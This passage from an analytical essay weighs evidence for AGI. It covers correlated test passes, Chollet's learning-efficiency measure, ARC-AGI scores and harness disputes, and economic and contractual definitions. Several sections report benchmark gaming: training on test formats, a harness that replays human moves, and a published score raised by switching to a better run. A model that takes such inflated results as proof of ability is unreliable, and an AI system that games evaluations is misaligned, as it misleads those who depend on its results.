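Now suppose that one narrow system in five comes from a developer who trained for the whole list. These systems pass each condition 90% of the time, and the other narrow systems pass each only 15% of the time. The average for narrow systems is still 30% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), so anyone who studied the conditions one at a time would notice no change. But the probability that a narrow system passes all four has gone up from less than 1% to 13%:

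0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.13

A general system passes all four 66% of the time. Four passes therefore multiply the odds by only 5 instead of 81.

| Conditions passed | Probability that the system is general, if passes are independent | The same, if one narrow system in five was trained for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 35% |
| 4 | 90% | 36% |

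The third and fourth passes barely raise the probability in the right-hand column, because a system that has passed two conditions is probably either general or trained for the list, and both kinds are equally likely to pass the rest. If the observer knows that the developer trained for all four conditions, the probability in this example stays at 10% however many the system passes.

Shieber describes an even more extreme case, in which a six-line program passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have an excellent conversation with a person, so the two passes together are no evidence of the program's ability. The Metaculus conditions don't allow that trick, but the same problem arises whenever a single cause other than general ability accounts for all the passes.

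A defender of the list could answer that one in five is far too many. If only one narrow system in fifty was trained for the list, and the average pass rate stays at 30%, four passes still raise the probability to 79%. Colbourn's observation that nobody seemed to be building such a system would support a low number. But the relevant systems are those put forward as having met the conditions, and developers who trained for the conditions are much more likely to put a system forward than developers who had never read the list.

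Training for many tasks also doesn't have to produce a narrow system. If a developer trained a model for four thousand varied tasks, its passes would be correlated too, but it would be able to do four thousand things. Passing a longer list is stronger evidence of general ability, partly because training for a long enough list becomes hard to distinguish from building a general system.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

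People who think AI systems have met reasonable conditions often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by deciding, whenever a machine passes a test, that the test didn't matter. On 2 February 2026, Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The four, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, answered yes.

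They began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they argued that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and should judge machines the same way. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they wrote. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that the leading language models had reached the expert tier, and that asking for more would hold machines to a higher standard than individual people. They complained in particular that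 industry leaders, with profits in mind, demand perfect reliability or instant learning.

The comparison with people is fair when we are defining general intelligence. If someone who can't prove a new theorem is still generally intelligent, a machine shouldn't need to prove one. The comparison is weaker when we are judging evidence, because the same score can make general ability likely in a person but not in a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin illustrated this with fruit in a comment on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. It is no longer enough if you learn that many people have spent years making objects that look like fruit and that the shop may stock them, because a fake is then more likely to look like a real apple. Maudlin concluded that how a machine came about is relevant evidence, and that using it isn't a bias in favour of humans.

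He went further when another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him. He said no, because the table machine shows that perfect output can come from something unintelligent. He added that language models prove such a system can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He also discards a useful part of the odds argument, since Shieber's numbers show that a long open conversation all but rules out at least one unintelligent explanation.

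Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that the people announcing AGI are the ones who have changed the standard for it. They made this argument in Nature and, at greater length, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which concerns the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and say that the term meant flexible competence in new situations until some people started to equate it with benchmark scores. They also point out that developers increasingly train on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them.

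The accusation is only partly fair. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is at least as demanding a definition as Legg and Hutter's, and it doesn't define intelligence by benchmarks. Chen and his co-authors used tests as evidence of general intelligence, and their opponents mostly dispute how good that evidence is. The two sides do disagree about whether the definition should include autonomy. The Nature comment compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and concludes that a system needn't set its own goals to be intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count goal-directed behaviour among the original criteria, and the 2007 definition supports them.

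Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. One of their examples is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. That is a difference in behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as ratings would have detected it without any knowledge of the models' internal workings. The example shows that the usual tests are too coarse, but it doesn't show that behaviour can't settle the matter.

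Some readers thought the Nature comment applied its standard somewhat inconsistently. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, noted that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then calls it anthropocentric to require control of a body, which humans have. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought that the four set the bar low when it suited them. They excuse a model from matching number theorists at number theory because no one person has mastered every field, but the commenter objected that no one person has a model's memory or computing power either. The commenter compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that "we achieved flight" because its path resembles a bird's.

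### A changed definition or a discovered flaw

After a system passes the test, a critic can still deny that it is general in two ways that look similar. The critic can change the definition of "general" so that the system no longer qualifies, or keep the definition and argue that narrow systems pass the test more often than people thought. Changing the definition is moving the goalposts, but the argument about the pass rate may rest on an honest discovery about the test.

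Chess is the clearest example of such a discovery. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could do almost nothing else, so people could see that Hofstadter had been wrong about chess without redefining intelligence.

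That suggests a way to check whether an objection is honest. If a test was easier to pass with narrow ability than people believed, a system that passed it should fail at related tasks that a person with the same score would find easy. The critic should be able to name some of those tasks before the system is tested on them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly do this. They claim that models which do well in tests get worse after even modest changes in conditions, and cite medical models that stay accurate without key inputs but become unstable after small changes in the data. Developers can refute such a claim with better models, and the critics would then have to withdraw it.

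Alfredo Vannacci's letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), does worse by this standard. He argues that we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, but needn't infer it in a language model because statistical prediction of the next piece of text already explains what the model does. To establish AGI, he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. But any machine's mechanism accounts for what it does, whether or not the machine is intelligent, and a complete neuroscience would account for what people do in the same way. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it gets a new mathematics problem right. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle,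 but it is hard to think of a result that would satisfy him.

The date of an objection can also show that it wasn't invented to explain away a success. Block published his objection to conversation tests in 1981, when no program could pass one. If a system meets the four conditions on Anthony's list in 2027, fergusq will be able to point to a comment from January 2026 saying that this could happen without general intelligence. A forecaster who treats the list as a definition of AGI, and notices what the 100-hour limit leaves out only after the question resolves, will find it harder to answer the charge of explaining away a success.

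## The case for testing how fast a system learns new tasks

Anthony tried to measure learning with the 100-hour limit on Montezuma's Revenge, but he didn't count practice on similar games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a measure of intelligence must account for all relevant practice and built-in knowledge. AI researchers had mostly measured how well a finished system performed at a task they had picked in advance. Chollet objected that developers can raise that kind of performance by adding more practice or built-in knowledge.

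Engineers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it priors, the knowledge they put into it before it starts to learn. A chess program may contain its programmers' ideas about what makes a position good. Engineers can also give the system more experience, which for a machine mostly means training data. With unlimited data, even a hash table, which only looks up stored answers, could do well at a task without being able to generalise. Block's table of conversations would need more storage than the universe has, but a table for a quiz with a known set of questions is small. A high score may therefore reflect the engineers' cleverness or the size of the dataset.

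Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one player masters a new card game in ten hands and another needs ten million, they end up equally skilled, but the player who needed ten hands is the better learner. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. The terms mean the following:

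- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. It is the share of the solution that the simplest way of succeeding in practice doesn't already contain.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it saw the task.
- Experience is the share it picked up from practice. Only relevant and new information counts, so seeing the same example twice adds nothing.

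The full version also weights each task by its importance and averages over the different courses of practice a system might receive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and a program both reach a skill of 0.9 at a new puzzle game. The person starts with priors of 0.2, such as knowing that walls block movement, and gains 0.1 of experience from a few minutes of play. The later levels are unlike the early ones, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The person's result is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.5. The program starts with priors of 0.1 and gains 0.8 of experience from weeks of training on close copies of the game, so its generalisation difficulty is only 0.1. Its result is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.1, a fifteenth of the person's, although they play equally well.

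Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines them through the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, and no general method can find that length. He used the definition to guide the design of tests. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and the test should limit practice and state which priors it assumes, so that people and machines start from comparable positions.

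One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, as Chollet's definition implies, but grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable. A model that needed trillions of words of training but could now do any office job would score badly on Chollet's formula, though few employers would care how much training it had needed. But even people who reject the definition can use Chollet's approach to detect a system that passes a test without being generally intelligent, because a developer can't prepare a system for a specific task that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen.

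### Grid puzzles

Chollet built such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and use only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and symmetry. The puzzles used for official scoring are private.

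In 2020, 913 teams competed to solve these puzzles on the data-science site Kaggle. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest version of the test, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. Its programmers had written a library of basic grid operations, and the program searched combinations of them for one that fitted the examples. In Chollet's terms, the programmers supplied the priors, and a fast computer made up for the program's lack of insight. About a fifth of the test therefore didn't require the ability he wanted to measure. Programs of this type dominated for the next three years.

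Language models did even worse for a long time. They went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a December 2024 statement by Chollet (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles. In that year's competition, a smaller system reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark, lists a score of 55.5% for the team MindsAI.

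Chollet called o3's result a "step-function increase", but he said that ARC-AGI was not an acid test for AGI. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which quotes that remark, adds that the puzzles have a very specific structure. Unlike most real-world problems, every puzzle has a single correct answer, and the solver only has to find the simplest rule that fits.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but several interacting rules per puzzle. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, up from thirty seconds. The best entry in the 2025 competition, from a team at Nvidia, solved 24% with a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

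ARC Prize suspects that training on the format accounts for part of the improvement. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC-AGI has its own convention for which colour each number represents. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It must have seen ARC-AGI material in training and recognised the format.

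*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a laboratory could go much further. The laboratory could have a model invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, few of the private ones would differ much from something in the training data. Each private puzzle would still be new, but the model would have more experience and the puzzles would have a lower generalisation difficulty, so the same score would indicate much less intelligence. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

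The colours alone are weak evidence for that belief. ARC-AGI's public data and code are widely available online, so a model could learn the convention without solving any puzzles in training. The slip also doesn't show how many of Gemini 3's answers were due to its familiarity with the format.

Models that do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but badly on the games that followed in ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model from October scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. A person who solved four fifths of the harder puzzles would presumably cope with the games. But the games also require a model to keep track of a long series of moves, which might explain why these two models scored so low on them.

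### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, explained the change in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that reality is interactive, and that static benchmarks can't measure interactive intelligence.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what the goal is, and has to find out by experiment. Each later level combines what the player learned in earlier levels with something new. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and the designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols.

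The designers also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. To check this, they asked whether a single program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and reserves the last 55 for its competition.

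When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The testers were members of the public with no training, and ARC Prize dropped any game that fewer than two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

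The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level, ARC Prize takes roughly the median number of actions used by people who completed it, divides that by the number the AI system used, and squares the result. If the median is 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money. Later levels count for more because a player can complete the early ones by luck.

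*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the score covers only part of Chollet's formula because it counts only experience within the game. A system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, and what it learned before the test doesn't lower it either. ARC Prize relies on the novelty of the games to make earlier practice useless. If the games resembled something in a model's training data, the score would not count that practice, just as Anthony's 100 hours do not.

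### From 0.50% to 99.9%

At release, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's staff read 160 of those two models' attempts to find out what had gone wrong. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't stop it from passing that level, but it did cause trouble on the next one, and the model never recovered. This shows why the designers gave later levels more weight, since a model can pass an early level without understanding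 the game.

By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. At its maximum effort setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

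The result surprised ARC Prize, which made the test and had expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. Astra instead tended to work out a game's rules early and then play efficiently. In its notes, it invented a compact algebra for each game to record positions, the lengths of moving parts and planned sequences of moves.

Astra was less efficient by other measures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated that powering a tester's brain with electricity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or money. Chollet's definition is based on information and includes neither.

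Others soon caught up. In November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, such results can come from either harness, so they aren't necessarily comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Still, no leading model could begin to solve the test in March, and by November the top scores were too close to 100% to show much further progress.

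### What the model remembers between moves

The dispute over the harnesses began when ARC Prize launched the games and refused to use any special harness for its official scores. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding", and worried that people would build their own understanding of the games into the harness. To show the risk, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people.

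ARC Prize also had evidence from a more serious harness that researchers at Duke University had built. *ARC-AGI-3* names three public games that the researchers had in mind when they built it. On a variant of a fourth game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a fifth, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that the benefits of such a harness don't carry over to unseen games, but these results seem to show that they carry over unpredictably. ARC Prize also concluded that the model could see and process the game perfectly well once it had the right software, which later helped ARC Prize's critics.

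The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% scandalous and linked it to the fluid intelligence that Chollet tests for and AI struggles with. Then, on 29 July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI argued that two features of the official software, or harness, were lowering the scores.

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the user normally doesn't see this text. The official harness discarded it after every move. Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes it had made, but it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. The harness also kept only the most recent 175,000 characters of the session, enough for about forty full pictures of the screen at one character for each of its 4,096 cells. Some games take hundreds of moves, so by the later levels the harness had dropped the record of how the model learned the rules.

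OpenAI's alternative setup kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. With both settings on, Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer can turn them on.

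ARC Prize mostly accepted the point. According to the technology site Noqta, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but would allow general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize began reporting results with both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which has the two features that OpenAI had turned on.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

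| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

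More effort generally raised scores a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where the differences between 98% and 99.9% may be noise because ARC Prize doesn't average over several runs. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level of effort, since the model didn't have to keep rediscovering what it had already worked out.

In the bottom row, Astra with the Standard harness unexpectedly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A possible explanation is that a model with its private reasoning turned off does more of its working in the visible reply, which this harness lets it keep. The same row suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the Provider Adapter's advantage. With private reasoning turned off, there should be little of it to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling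 of long sessions probably accounts for much of that gain.

OpenAI's launch post made the models harder to compare. Its table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness, and explained Astra's different settings in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness with Sol's 7.8%, and said TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. A commenter on a Hacker News mirror, intenex, quoted a note from OpenAI's chart that put Sol at roughly 30% with the newer harness. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol with the Standard harness and, if the quoted figure is right, about three times as high with the newer one.

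Forlini (2026) also reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised Astra's score from 98.6% in a draft of the post to 99.9% in the published version. The lower score matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the higher one matches its result at high effort, so OpenAI seems simply to have switched to the better run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal because the model and its settings are often still changing just before a launch. The argument about AGI depends heavily on the choice of harness but is unaffected by this change in score.

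### Missing ability or artificial handicap

The case for preferring 62.7% is that knowing what to remember is part of intelligence. The Standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve each game and lets it write notes. If Astra still failed, it must have written down the wrong things or failed to use its notes. A generally intelligent system shouldn't depend on its developer's software to avoid that. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Standard harness also treats every company's model alike, whereas each company designs its own memory features.

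But ARC Prize didn't test people under those conditions. The people it tested had no notepad, but they didn't need one because they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person with severe amnesia, with only a list of past moves and some hurried notes, would probably do badly at these games, and we would blame their memory. If they still scored 62.7%, we might think they were remarkably clever. ARC Prize's policy is to test machines and people by the same procedure as far as possible, and the Provider Adapter comes closer to that in this respect.

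Chollet's formula suggests checking whether a harness contains information about the tasks. The recorded human moves contain complete solutions, so they are priors that someone has supplied to the system. A set of strategies for exploring grid games also supplies priors, but fewer. A feature that keeps a model's own thoughts, or summarises any long conversation, contains nothing about the games, so the model still has to learn about each game by playing it.

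If the second harness supplied the missing ability, a weaker model should do nearly as well with it. OpenAI gave Sol essentially the same two features, and Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra's results. The features helped both models a great deal but clearly weren't sufficient. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on its own, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. That result seems to fit this view less well. The harness may have given Opus 5 a better memory or a good deal of advice.

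On balance, the Provider Adapter mostly removed a handicap, so 99.9% is the better estimate of how well Astra learns these games. The 62.7% result still reflects a real weakness, because an assistant that works for months will sometimes have to rely on its own notes. OpenAI seems to see this weakness too. Because repeated summaries lose details, it has given Astra a feature in Codex for writing notes and searching earlier parts of a long session.

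TNW's strongest objection was that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection depends on what counts as "one system", which also matters for the "unified" clause on Metaculus. A model by itself is a large file of numbers that can't remember anything from one request to the next, and some software has to pass it each new picture. Even the Standard harness is software that someone designed. If only the bare model counts, no language model has ever played a game. OpenAI also sells the memory features with the model, as TNW acknowledged.

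It might be better to distinguish software that would work unchanged on other tasks from software that someone made for the task being tested. Anthony drew a similar distinction when he excluded sub-systems specialised to the tasks on his list. Memory and compaction are general, but code that Astra writes for itself is harder to classify. In another setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra had a sandbox for running programs and wrote its own maze solver and combat rules for a single game. Those programs were specialised, but Astra made them during the test, much as a person might draw a map. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no computer to program.

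ARC Prize expects the line between models and outside harnesses to move as companies build the most general ideas from harnesses into their models. It cites the precedent of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and became part of OpenAI's o1. If retained reasoning becomes standard, people may find it strange that models were once tested without it.

### A step change, but not AGI

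ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the leading models can do and cited meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that they did not yet have the evidence to call it AGI, though others were less cautious.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, or more so. Six months earlier, no model could do anything similar. But the games are one narrow family of skills. Each has fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Learning them efficiently is necessary for AGI under ARC Prize's definition, since people can do it, but it isn't sufficient, because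 the definition covers every skill a human can acquire.

ARC Prize has a second reason for caution, although it didn't present it as one. It believes an AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, and in September Astra earned less than two-thirds of the available score with that harness.

The reservation also came before the 99.9% score. Chollet had made the same point about the first version of the test in 2024, and ARC Prize says it announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Still, ARC Prize had encouraged people to read more into the scores. It put AGI in the benchmark's name and wanted the official scores to help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. Someone who took 0.50% in March to mean that models were very far from AGI could reasonably have taken 99.9% in September to mean that they were almost there.

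The praise also needs some caution, because Chollet had described o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1 in almost the same words, and sixteen months later ARC Prize wrote that leading models had probably trained on that format. The same could happen with the games if a laboratory generated thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and trained a model to explore them. The model might become very good at learning grid games without getting better at learning anything else. OpenAI says that its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement is about the harness, not the training.

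ARC Prize looks for signs of overfitting by comparing scores on the public and private games, but its account of which set is harder has changed. In April it described the private games as much harder for both people and AI. The November version of its testing policy says the public games are harder than the private ones it uses for commercial models. The comparison can't reveal much until it is clear which set should be easier. Even then, training on a wide enough range of imitations would raise scores on both sets, so the comparison would miss it. None of this shows that Astra's result came from such training, and a model that invents a notation for each new game is doing some of the learning on the spot. But neither the score nor anything else within the 135 games can separate that learning from skill at the format.

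ARC Prize plans a new test, as it did after each of the last two. It describes the gap between AI and human abilities as a moving target, and each version of the test is supposed to measure that gap. On that view, no single version can show that AGI has arrived, and the series should end only when its designers can no longer find anything that people learn easily and AI systems don't.

The next version may not measure that kind of gap. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to build better versions of itself. Until now it has kept only tasks that at least some untrained members of the public could do, so a failure showed that a system lacked something people have. Hardly any members of the public could invent a new technology or design a better AI system, so a model could fail at both and still match the human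 testers at everything they can do.

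## The case for judging by real work instead of tests

A system that learns unfamiliar games quickly may still be of no use to an employer. Some people therefore want to recognise AGI by the work it does in the economy. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the blogger amistrongeryet wrote that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job". Jobs are hard to rehearse because nobody writes down everything they involve. A receptionist answers the phone and books appointments, but also calms angry visitors and notices when the fire door is open. An employer who has used a system for a year has seen it deal with many problems that no test designer thought of.

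Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs included paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor.

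The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test above two other practical tests, which require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house or earn a degree at a human university. At least eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs require someone to clean, lift, repair or assemble things, so a system without a robot body could do at most 14, or 64%. These physical jobs, like Barnett's model car, would count against such a system even if it had every human mental ability.

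OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, machines have to do better than people, whereas Nilsson wanted only acceptable work. However, they don't have to do every job, and the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". In a town with nine cleaners who earn $30,000 each and a banker who earns $300,000, a system that outperformed only the banker would cover a tenth of the jobs but 53% of the pay.

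"Outperform" also combines how many kinds of work a system can do with how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates the two in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while he considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate. A system as versatile as an ordinary person would fail the charter's definition if it weren't better than professionals at most jobs.

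Both definitions refer to AI programs or systems in the plural, and neither has anything like Anthony's unified clause, so a thousand programs that each did one job could pass. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, but jobs that specialised machines can do also count towards his fraction. Automatic exchanges took over the work of most telephone operators without any general intelligence. Employers also redesign jobs to suit simple machines, as when a person scrapes the plates and loads them into a dishwashing machine.

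### A threshold of $100 billion

OpenAI's definition of AGI once had financial consequences. From 2019, the company licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would have no rights to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI (VentureBeat, *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’*), so it could end much of what Microsoft had paid for. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

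A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added the condition that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes this from a December 2024 report by the news site The Information.

A narrow system could easily meet this definition of AGI, because profits depend on customers and competitors as well as on what a system can do. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to 50 million people and makes $200 a year in profit from each. It would make $100 billion in ten years, even if the chatbot couldn't do anyone's accounts. The threshold could also miss a real AGI, because a developer that gave its system away, or had to match a rival's low prices, might never make that much profit.

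But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. On that reading, the chatbot wouldn't qualify, and the profit threshold mainly protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI. The threshold was still vague, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the money. OpenAI was making losses and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the companies might have had to argue over forecasts.

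OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel did so, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, OpenAI named neither the experts nor the criteria they would use. Like the three people who would settle a dispute over Anthony's question, the panel might have had to decide what a loosely worded definition meant.

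The panel arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contract's definition and procedure were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone.

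Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had used a much lower financial bar that spring. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* (Kahn, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. According to R&D World, Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. His condition required little breadth, because a viral app needs one good idea and some luck, whereas people at a company like Nvidia have to solve thousands of different problems over decades.

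### Ten tasks and a bet

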